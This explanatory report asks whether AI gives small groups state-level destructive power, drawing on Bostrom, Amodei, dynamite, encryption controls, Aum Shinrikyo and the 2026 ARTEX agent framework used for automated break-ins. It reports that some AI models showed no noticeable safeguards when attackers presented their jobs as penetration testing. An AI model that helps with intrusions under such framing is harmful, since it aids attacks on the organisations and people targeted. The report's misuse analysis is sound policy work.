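# Can Small Groups Now Do What Once Took a State or a Large Company? AI and Security Regulation

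## The claim and how to test it

Governments have long assumed that only a few large organisations have the most dangerous capabilities. Building an atomic bomb took a national programme, and a long espionage campaign against foreign ministries took an intelligence service. Governments could therefore focus treaties, export licences and inspections on one another and on a few companies. Many writers now argue that this assumption no longer holds, because one person with a good artificial intelligence (AI) model can do work that used to need a team of experts, and that security regulation therefore has to change.

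The technology at issue is mostly the large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions and write software. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Companies usually run frontier models on their own computers, with safeguards (training, filters and account rules) meant to stop the models from helping with harmful tasks. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. In this report, a small group is an individual or a team of up to a few dozen people without the backing of a state or a large company.

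Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some capabilities for doing great harm used to belong only to states and large companies.
2. Barriers such as cost, skill and scarce materials kept them there.
3. AI lowers the barriers.
4. Many more people can therefore do great harm.
5. Rules built to watch a few large actors no longer suffice.

Two of these inferences need more support than they usually get. Lower barriers put great harm within reach of more people only if AI lowers the barrier that was stopping them. Having more people capable of such harm justifies new rules only if some of them would attack and existing measures, such as guarding materials or repairing software, would not stop them.

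### From Joy to Amodei

The argument is older than today's AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, contrasted the weapons of the twentieth century with what might come out of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required almost unobtainable raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. Joy wrote that the newer technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." The word "alone" matters most here, because it means that knowledge would be the only remaining barrier. Joy called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

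In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. Bostrom argues that with "easy nukes", individuals would destroy many cities, because any large population contains a few people who would want to, out of hatred, delusion, curiosity or a plan for extortion. He calls people who would destroy civilisation, even if they themselves would lose a great deal, the "apocalyptic residual".

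The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably intercept every individual who prepares a crime, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. That is a very high bar, and harm far below it would still matter to a regulator.

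The more destructive an attack is, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom compares two teams of five semi-skilled people, each working for a year. One makes a single bulky, low-yield nuclear device, and most cities would probably survive if that method spread. The other makes a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, and if that method spread, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

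Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, applied the argument to AI in *Democratizing harm*, published by Brookings in 2021. Kreps wrote that AI-powered drones, cyberattacks and online information operations had been limited to well-resourced states and the groups they sponsored until a few years earlier, but that cheap commercial AI was now opening all three to other groups, including terrorists, hackers and drug traffickers. One can accept that AI empowers small groups and still reject tight control of the technology. Kreps, for example, judged outright bans unenforceable because AI had already spread too far, and preferred software restrictions in commercial robots, more technical training and shared norms among democracies.

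By 2026, companies that track hackers were saying the change had already happened. Townsend (2026) reported Google's version in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put it most bluntly in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), writing that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals.

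### Skill and the wish to kill

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the dangers of AI, extracts of which appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He argues that small groups have rarely caused mass death because it takes both motive and ability, which rarely occur together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament, a promising career and a great deal to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers can carry out a school shooting but cannot make a plague. Amodei suspects that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. He fears that an AI model could give the loner the specialist's ability, because it could coach an average person through the whole process over weeks or months, as technical support staff talk a customer through a repair.

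There have been exceptions. Amodei names Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people in 17 years. Joy had already said that the world was "lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist".

In a passage that Axios quotes, Amodei concedes that many terrorists are "at least relatively well-educated". The economist Alan Krueger studied members of Hezbollah's militant wing and told Princeton Alumni Weekly, in *What makes a terrorist?*, that both leaders and foot soldiers were more likely to have finished high school or college than other people from the same parts of Lebanon. His finding does not refute Amodei, because a college degree does not by itself give someone the ability to grow a virus. But it is not reassuring, because people with a fair general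 education and no specialist training have the most to gain from an AI tutor, and that description would fit many of the militants he studied.

### What keeps a capability out of reach

A barrier can consist of money, skill, labour, materials, computing power or secrecy. Skill and labour are easy to confuse. Skill is the barrier when a task needs knowledge that few people have, and labour is the barrier when it needs fairly ordinary knowledge applied for thousands of hours, which a small group doesn't have.

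Finding a particular person from scraps of online information is partly that kind of laborious task. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) points out that much of the necessary data is free or cheap, and that the cost of analysts to sift it has protected most people. Anthropic's researchers gave models sets of invented social media posts and asked which accounts belonged to the same person. The median set ran to about 37,000 words, which would take a human analyst roughly two and a half hours to read before starting any systematic analysis. Claude Mythos Preview, the best performer, delivered its full assessment in about 11 minutes. The time saving would probably carry over to real data, but the accuracy scores may not, because a model wrote the posts and they read somewhat unnaturally.

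In the same research, models wrote guidance software for simulated drones, but Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because a group with perfect instruction in bomb design would still lack the several kilograms of enriched uranium it needs. AI therefore matters most where skill or labour was the binding barrier, the one that would still stop a group if all the others disappeared. AI lowers the barrier of secrecy less than that of skill or labour, but more than that of materials. Bostrom doubts that secrecy can hold for long anyway, since other scientists will rediscover what a government hides.

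Barriers also fall without AI. As tools become cheaper and simpler, capabilities normally spread from their first holders to many others. This process is called diffusion, and Audrey Cronin's history of weapons traces it back well before computers. Crediting AI with a change therefore requires measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other tools they already have, such as a search engine. Bostrom observes that a dangerous technology may need specialists and special equipment for its first several years. Such an interval between first appearance and wide availability is called an adaptation buffer, and a government can use it to prepare.

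### Tool, task and result

People who discuss "nation-state-level" capability tend to treat three questions as one: whether a small group can get the tool, whether it can complete the task with it, and whether the result matches what a state achieves.

The first question is usually the easiest to answer. Anthropic's misuse report mentions PentAGI, a framework anyone can download that lets AI agents automate the stages of a break-in.

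Completing the task is harder to establish, because a real attack is a chain of steps and fails if any step fails. Suppose an attack has ten steps and an amateur has an 80 per cent chance at each. The attack succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. If AI raises every step to 90 per cent, the figure rises to about 35 per cent. But if AI makes nine steps certain and leaves the tenth at 5 per cent, the attack succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. Some evidence suggests that real uplift is uneven in this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divided cyberattacks into 14 standard tactics and estimated that AI helped more with three of them (gaining entry, running malicious code and doing the final damage) than with the other eleven, though with wide variation.

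Two cases from Anthropic's misuse report show how misleading it can be to measure results by counting victims. One criminal, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion collective, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A Russian operator, whom Anthropic links to state espionage, targeted a little over 20 organisations. But a thief can choose whichever targets are easiest to breach, while the Russian operator was after particular people and firms, including Ukrainian officials and drone makers, and compromised the companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach them.

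Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is the judgement of its investigators, who chose their most notable cases and had no comparison group of attackers working without AI.

Small groups are even less able to achieve political results. Gwern, in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, quotes a researcher who examined 28 well-known terrorist campaigns and found that none achieved its stated policy goals by attacking civilians. The harm matters to a regulator even if the attacker gains nothing, but this finding means that "the power of a state" is often the wrong description of what a small group acquires.

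### A simple model of attacks

A little arithmetic shows why the number of capable people matters so much. Let *N* be the number of people able to attempt a certain kind of attack, *p* the share of them who try in a given year, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. Then:

expected successful attacks per year = *N* × *p* × *s*

This example uses one in a million for *p* and 0.1 for *s*, which are illustrative values and not estimates for any real weapon. If 10,000 specialists have the ability, the formula gives 0.001 attacks a year, or one every 1,000 years. If AI extends the ability to 10 million people and nothing else changes, it gives one attack a year. If attacks occur independently, the chance of at least one in a decade rises from about 1 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

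Improving existing specialists' chances of success cannot produce a jump that large. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. In the example, tripling *s* shortens the wait from 1,000 years to about 330, and even perfect help would raise the rate only tenfold, because *s* cannot exceed 1. The alarming part of the argument therefore depends on AI giving the capability to people who now lack it. Evidence that AI makes experts faster does not establish this.

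Estimates of *p* are close to guesswork. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which in a world of eight billion means over 8,000 people. But that is a guess about how many people are disposed to attack, and the number who would act in any one year could be much smaller. Reducing *p* may also help less than hoped. With 10 million capable people, halving *p* halves the expected number of attacks, but the chance of at least one in a decade is still above 99 per cent. If a single success is enough for catastrophe, as in Bostrom's worst scenarios, halving *p* barely reduces the risk.

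Murray and colleagues have built a much fuller model of the same type for nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per attack, using estimates from cybersecurity experts and from language models prompted to act as experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, total risk was higher with the AI of 2025 than without it, and all four factors contributed to the increase. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, which fits poorly with the idea that it mainly empowers the weak. The experts' estimates of uplift varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The number of attackers, which matters most in the simple model, is therefore among the least certain factors, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact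 figures.

Among other things, the simple formula ignores that *p* may change as *N* grows. If Amodei is right about specialists, their *p* is unusually low and the newcomers' is higher, which makes the jump larger than the example suggests. The jump could also be smaller. Amodei suggests that the best objection is that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a project of several months, even with an AI to guide them. They may also find disease unattractive as a weapon because it could infect them too and is hard to aim. Amodei considers this flimsy protection, given how much time and effort ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers were willing to spend.

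Defences change as well. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says that AI could increase the number of attackers able to threaten power grids and water systems, but could also help defenders find the weaknesses first. To help defenders find such weaknesses, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to emulate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant. Better defence lowers *s* in the formula, but *s* would have to fall a thousandfold to cancel the thousandfold rise in *N* above. Harm per attack also varies, but the formula counts a year with one stolen customer database the same as a year with one epidemic.

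It is also uncertain whether the trend exists. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Bostrom in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage, whether by guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. The lack of such data proves little about very rare events, since a risk could rise from one attack in 1,000 years to one in 100 and still leave decades without an attack. But it is fair to ask for such data on hacking, where incidents are common.

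### Five questions for each case

Cases as different as code-breaking and drone warfare become comparable if one puts the same questions to each.

- Which barrier fell? "AI made it easier" is too vague. If the barrier was labour, cheaper AI will lower it further. If it was a scarce material, an AI model may have had little to do with the change.
- For whom did it fall? Security researchers grade cyber operations on a five-level scale from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. Help that lets a professional team work faster is a different finding from help that turns an amateur into a professional.
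- By how much? The answer needs a comparison with what the same people could do using older tools. Anthropic looks at speed, scale and depth, while Murray and colleagues separate the chance of success, the number of attacks and the value of the targets within reach.
- Which barrier remains? A group that can now write the software may still lack a laboratory, an explosive, a way into one particular network or the patience to finish.
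- Where could a regulator act? One place is the model, through access control (rules or technical measures that decide who may use it, or some of its abilities) or through monitoring, which means watching how people use models or computing power in order to detect misuse. Another is the remaining barrier, for instance the sale of a material that the attacker still has to buy. Both belong to nonproliferation, the strategy of keeping a dangerous capability in few hands. A regulator can also start from the target and require its owner to repair it, which is a form of resilience and works whoever the attacker is.

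## Before AI: dynamite, encryption and Aum Shinrikyo

Small groups gained new powers several times before AI, and governments tried to stop them with mixed results. Revolutionaries had dynamite within fifteen years of its invention. Encryption software spread despite American export controls, and its effects were mostly good. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to produce effective biological weapons, even though it had far more money than most terrorist groups.

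### Dynamite

In 1867 the Swedish inventor Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, the first high explosive that people could store and detonate safely. He meant it for mining and construction. The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin notes in *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020) that it sold cheaply, at 36 cents a pound in Oregon, and that the public could then buy explosives at a hardware store or by post.

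Revolutionaries soon began using dynamite as a weapon. In 1881 the People's Will, a Russian group, assassinated Tsar Alexander II. Irish republicans also took up dynamite, as did anarchists, who wanted to abolish the state. Many anarchists believed in "propaganda of the deed", the idea that a spectacular attack wins more followers than a pamphlet. New undersea telegraph cables carried news of each "dynamiting" around the world. According to Cronin, the attacks killed or injured thousands of civilians.

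Cronin's book *Power to the People* (2020) tries to explain why some technologies reach violent groups and others do not. In what she calls a closed technological revolution, governments and experts control the new technology because it is expensive, rare and hard to build. Her examples are nuclear weapons and radar. In an open one, anybody can buy the technology, modify it and find uses its inventor never planned. Cronin adds in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* that closed technologies "proliferate" while open ones "diffuse" through ordinary commerce.

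In her account, violent groups rarely use the most advanced weapons. They look for ones that are accessible, cheap, simple, effective, and easy to carry and hide. It helps if the weapon suits many settings, combines well with other new technologies and has some symbolic appeal. Dynamite had all these traits. Armies mostly wanted explosives for long-range artillery and found dynamite too shattering and unstable for that, so terrorists were ahead of soldiers in making small bombs.

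Her main evidence is a count of 1,291 bombings. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of her book, reports that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This fits the idea that supply drove the attacks. But manufacturers presumably built their factories near mines, railways and industrial cities, where one would also expect to find angry workers, so distance alone can't show whether supply or anger drove the attacks. The University of Stirling's *Bach Jensen*, a summary of work by the historian Richard Bach Jensen, lists ideology, repression and economic problems alongside dynamite as causes of the anarchist wave. In the simple model of attacks, dynamite raised the number of people able to attack and their chance of success, while the wish to attack came mostly from politics.

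Cronin's other main case, the AK-47 rifle, began as a closed technology. The Soviet Union kept it secret for years, then supplied it to allies, many of which built their own factories. Rebels won 34.9 per cent of their wars between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950. According to a review in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), Cronin thinks the rifle contributed to the increase but was not the only reason for it.

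In the same roundtable, the political scientist Deborah Avant objects that nearly all the traits on Cronin's list also make a technology useful to everybody else. She agrees with Cronin that regulating a technology need not stifle it, but says Cronin does not explain how to regulate one without stifling it.

Governments faced this difficulty with dynamite. Railways and mines depended on it, so officials were reluctant to restrict it even after a run of accidents and attacks. Nobel tried to keep control of it through patents and his own factories, but imitators produced as many as 125 varieties.

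When governments did act, they could act very fast. On 9 April 1883 the British government introduced a bill on explosive substances, and the House of Commons took it through every stage that day, according to Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, the official record. The House of Lords had a rule against taking two stages of a bill on one day, but Hansard records the motion to proceed regardless, and the bill passed both Houses that night. It allowed judges to question witnesses on oath before any arrest, compelled them to incriminate themselves and put the burden of proof on the accused. Preparing an offence could bring fourteen years' penal servitude. The Spectator's *News of the Week* remarked that nobody in the Commons seriously challenged the bill, although Lord Salisbury denounced it in the Lords.

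Policing expanded too. *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009) describes little-known joint efforts by states to control the anarchists. A later book by Jensen follows a secret diplomatic and police campaign from 1878 into the 1920s, in which some countries did much better than others.

Hammes, following Cronin, credits explosives laws with reducing dynamite attacks in Europe. The United States failed to regulate dynamite, and bombings there continued until the country dealt with their social causes. Hammes reports 216 American bombings between 1867 and 1934, and a bomb on Wall Street in 1920 killed at least 30 people. The comparison is only suggestive, because European governments were also tightening their policing in the same decades. Leaving dynamite unregulated did not spare Americans from state intrusion, either. In an essay for the Knight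 First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that the bombings spurred the growth of FBI surveillance.

Still, governments could regulate dynamite by licensing the factories that made it and the shops that sold it, without having to keep anyone from learning how explosives work.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, strong encryption was used mainly by armies, diplomats and intelligence services. The personal computer ended that, because an encryption method is a piece of mathematics that any computer can carry out.

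American officials feared that criminals would use encryption to communicate beyond the reach of the police. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the government put export controls on encryption software and proposed "backdoors", built-in ways for it to read private messages. For several years, American companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a fast computer to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸, far too many to search.

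In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. Copies soon turned up outside the United States. The government opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann under the Arms Export Control Act, which also covers weapons exports, and closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges.

By then the export controls were becoming hard to enforce and defend, for reasons that had little to do with any one programmer. People could copy a program for free and send it abroad in seconds while keeping the original, so customs officers had nothing to seize. Mathematicians had published the underlying methods in the 1970s, and programmers in other countries could write their own versions. The code was also short enough that protesters printed the source code of RSA, a widely used encryption method, on T-shirts, raising the question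 of whether the shirts counted as munitions. Judges began to treat source code as a form of speech, and companies complained that they were losing foreign customers. Court rulings and executive decisions had removed most of the restrictions by 2000.

The encryption controls mostly failed, though they did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years. A careful criminal could download Zimmermann's program, while the customers of law-abiding companies got weak encryption, which was roughly the opposite of what the government wanted.

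Kapoor and Narayanan use the episode to argue against drastic restrictions on AI, and point out that encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. Their argument applies only partly to AI. A government will struggle to control any software that people can copy freely, including open-weight AI models. But encryption turned out well in large part because it protects far more people than it harms, and nobody can kill a crowd with it directly.

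Congress faced a similar problem with bomb-making instructions. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making on the internet. Congress dropped that ban and eventually passed a version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.

### Aum Shinrikyo

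Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, renamed himself Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world and eventually decided to hasten it. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995, with about two dozen properties there and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Estimates of the cult's wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $1.5 billion. It recruited scientists, engineers and doctors, built its own laboratories and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Aum was therefore not a small group in the sense used here, although only about a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle personally carried out the attacks.

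The most detailed evidence on the cult's weapons work is in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the study, and his team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row.

Aum seriously pursued two biological agents, botulinum toxin and the bacterium that causes anthrax. In 1990 members sprayed large amounts of what they hoped was the toxin near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two US naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. In 1993 the cult sprayed its supposed anthrax from the roof of a building in a residential area. Residents complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack in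 1995.

Bleek thinks the programme most likely failed because Aum never had a dangerous strain of either organism. He thinks it would probably have failed even with the right strain, which the cult would have struggled to grow. If it had managed that, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and their crude methods would have reached few other people.

The chemical programme got further. On 27 June 1994 cult members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto. *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, gives a toll of eight dead and about 140 injured. On 20 March 1995 they released sarin on trains on three lines of the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people (a later count gives 14) and injuring more than 5,800. The injury figure counts everyone who received victims' benefits. Nearly 1,000 people needed hospital care.

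Asahara had planned for much more. The cult had almost completed a plant designed to make sarin on a military scale, but it was idle after an accident, and the leaders rushed the attack because they had learned that police raids were coming. That makes it weak evidence of what a better-prepared attack would do. Still, the toll was low for an organisation with its own chemists and factory. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), points out that a single gunman with no terrorist training killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. He adds that the Islamic State, which had some 30,000 fighters and for a time taxed a population larger than New York City's, produced only low-grade mustard gas and crude chlorine bombs.

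### Tacit knowledge

Aum got further with chemistry than with biology, which Danzig put down to the skills each requires. A trained chemist can follow the recipe, he said when the study came out, but with biology, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). This is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. The head of Aum's biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but had little practical experience with bacteria.

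Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* explains that the individual steps in biological work are not hard to understand, but each one involves dozens of small judgements that people learn through repetition and from mentors. Someone in an improvised laboratory may see a culture fail and not work out why for weeks, if ever.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, has made the most sustained case that this kind of knowledge is the main obstacle. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* finds that intangible factors, such as how people organise and share their work, held back South Africa's state programme as well as Aum. Secrecy makes the work harder, because scientists learn from one another and a clandestine group can't let its members talk freely to outsiders.

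Aum is weaker evidence for this view than it may seem. So much went wrong that no one can say which failure was decisive. If the cult never had a dangerous strain, it failed because it lacked a material, before its skill at the later steps mattered. But obtaining the right strain and recognising a harmless one also take some skill, so the barriers of material and skill overlap. Some of the trouble was due to incompetence, and Bleek warns that another group may be less inept.

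Aum also faced obstacles outside the laboratory. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* blames fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leaders. Members searched the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. In 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum took this as a sign that a raid was imminent and dismantled its weapons facilities.

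### What AI advice could have changed

The table gives judgements of how much a capable and willing AI adviser might have helped the cult overcome each obstacle. The second judgement is the most disputed.

| Obstacle | Could AI advice have helped? |
|---|---|
| Members did not understand why their work was failing | Yes, much of this was a lack of expert explanation |
| They lacked hands-on skill with bacteria | Partly; advice can correct mistakes but cannot replace practice |
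| They had no dangerous strain | Not much; someone still has to obtain the material |
| Secrecy cut them off from outside experts | Partly; an AI model is a private tutor, unless its provider is watching |
| Leaders chased fantasies and changed their minds | Not much; Asahara could have ignored good advice |
| They feared the police | No |

Amodei's worry about AI coaching amateurs depends on whether a model can supply hands-on skill. Ouagrham-Gormley argues, in a summary published by George Mason University (2024), that AI does not remove the knowledge barrier, because new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. A model that answers questions at any hour still seems likely to shorten the weeks of puzzlement that Second Thoughts describes, at least when the user can say what went wrong. But an amateur may not notice the detail that matters, and the model can't help with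 a detail the user doesn't report. Researchers have begun running trials with novices to settle the question.

Aum's record also makes AI's potential contribution today look larger than it is. The cult worked in the early 1990s, before search engines and online video. People can now get some of the help it lacked without any AI model, so that help would not count as uplift.

Terrorists may also prefer to use AI on weapons they already understand. Bergen cites Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but none of these uses involved weapons of mass destruction.

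Aum could have tried to order the strain it lacked from a legitimate culture collection. Bleek presumes it chose not to because investigators might have traced the purchase. If he is right, the risk of leaving ordinary purchase records deterred an organisation with hundreds of millions of dollars from using the simplest source, and advice from an AI model would not have made the order any harder to trace.

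## ARTEX: a free tool that automates break-ins

Hacking needs none of the materials that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Large break-ins have been out of most people's reach because they take skill and labour, the barriers that AI lowers most. So if AI is giving small groups the powers of states, we should see it early in hacking.

The clearest case so far is ARTEX, a free program that lets AI agents carry out most of a break-in. One engineer published it in the summer of 2026. By November, criminals and Chinese state-backed hackers were using it.

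### How it works

The developer meant ARTEX for penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its own systems and report the weak points before a criminal finds them. The work is legal and common, and much of it is tedious. A tester has to list every system the client has connected to the internet, check each one for known faults and follow up many leads that reveal no weakness.

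With ARTEX, AI agents do most of this. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the user describes a goal in plain language and the agents turn it into commands. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user has to connect one, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Roughly, a planning agent splits the goal into tasks, worker agents try them and report what they found, and the planner uses the results to decide what to do next. When an attempt fails, an agent changes it and tries again almost at once. If one finds a working password, the group can use it in the next attempt. A person can watch and step in.

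The American security company CrowdStrike estimates that the planning agents in a single break-in took in about 1.4 billion tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read, usually a little shorter than a word. Much of the total is probably repetition, because agents tend to reread the record of their earlier work at every step. The cost still depends heavily on the model's price. At an illustrative 10 cents per million tokens, 1.4 billion tokens cost $140, and at $5 per million they cost $7,000.

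This helps explain the FBI's report that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on the ARTEX installations that attackers control. The models are fairly capable and cheap, and they showed no noticeable safeguards when the user presented the job as penetration testing. The gap between open and closed models has also narrowed, so attackers lose less capability by avoiding the leading American models.

Google's threat analysts have seen hackers using Cairn and CyberStrikeAI, two frameworks similar to ARTEX, as well as PentAGI (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*).

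### From release to removal

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. The FBI dates the release to July 2026. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates it to August and adds that the press has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The FBI has traced malicious campaigns back to August, so misuse began within weeks of the release on either date.

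South Korean financial firms were among the early victims. In *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, CrowdStrike described a data-theft campaign but could not say who was behind it. The FBI considers the motive financial and estimates that the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

Attackers also used ARTEX against Japanese financial firms, and Greig writes that the attacks caused national scandals in both countries. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day, up from fewer than seven. AI is suspected of causing many of these breaches, but the figures do not show how many involved ARTEX. Many clients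 of a shared supplier can report the same breach, so attacks may have risen less steeply than reports.

On 8 October the developer, Autumn-27, took ARTEX off GitHub. In a statement quoted by Cox, the developer denied any link to the attacks, called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent", and promised to stop updating the tool and make its code private.

### The attacks after 8 October

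The largest known ARTEX campaign began nine days after the removal. CrowdStrike attributes it to Vapor Panda, a Chinese state-backed group it first identified in 2021. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that, from 17 October, the group combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack many high-value targets. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, the offices of a European president and prime minister, telephone companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear technology.

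How many of these attacks succeeded depends on what counts as success. Kapko reports about 140 compromised organisations, or 70 per cent of the targets, but that total combines confirmed break-ins with cases in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attackers got in. The Hacker News reports confirmed activity after the break-in, such as installing spying software and exploring the network, at nine organisations. Investigators may find more, but for now there is good evidence of useful access at fewer than one target in 20.

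A second Chinese state-backed group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, used ARTEX against ConnectWise, a company that sells software for managing other companies' computers. Breaking into such a supplier can give attackers a way into all its customers' systems. The FBI wrote in its notice of 13 November that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted the notice six days later, but in that text the attack resulted only in "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. The later wording describes far less harm and may be a correction, so 2,250 is not a reliable count of victims.

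Amazon, a large cloud computing provider, published its own findings on the same day as the FBI notice. Greig reports that Amazon found several separate groups with links to China using ARTEX for crime. One stole access keys for AI models and used them to run its search for more keys. Another used live deepfakes, which replace a person's face or voice during a video call, to get past the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges.

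The November notice came out during a run of outages at Microsoft, American banks and the Federal Aviation Administration, and some people suspected a connection. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused any of them.

On 5 December the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which widened its warning from ARTEX to all such tools. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the term American agencies now use for AI. The FBI wrote that the campaigns had hit government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October, but it named no victims and did not say how many incidents there had been.

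### Counting the consoles

Nobody knows how many people use ARTEX. The closest thing to a measurement comes from companies that scan the internet for its console, the web page where a user controls the agents. Three figures are circulating.

| Source of the figure | Period | Consoles found |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, a company that maps the internet | Early November | 1,465 |
| FBI, citing Censys | Early November | Over 1,600 |
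| The Hacker News | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal |

The first figure comes from Lake's *ARTEX* (2026), and the FBI's is probably a slightly later version of it. Both are counts of consoles visible at about one time. The last figure, 8,427, which ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) takes from The Hacker News, is a running total over almost six months, so it includes consoles that were online for only a day. If consoles were counted by internet address, a user who moved to a new rented server would also appear twice. The figures are therefore compatible, and the last one does not mean that use had grown fivefold since early November.

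Many of the consoles belong to security researchers studying ARTEX or penetration testers using it as intended, not to attackers. But scans can't detect a console behind a firewall, and the FBI thinks the true number of installations is probably much higher than scans show. A careful attacker would presumably hide the console, so scans find careless users more easily than competent ones.

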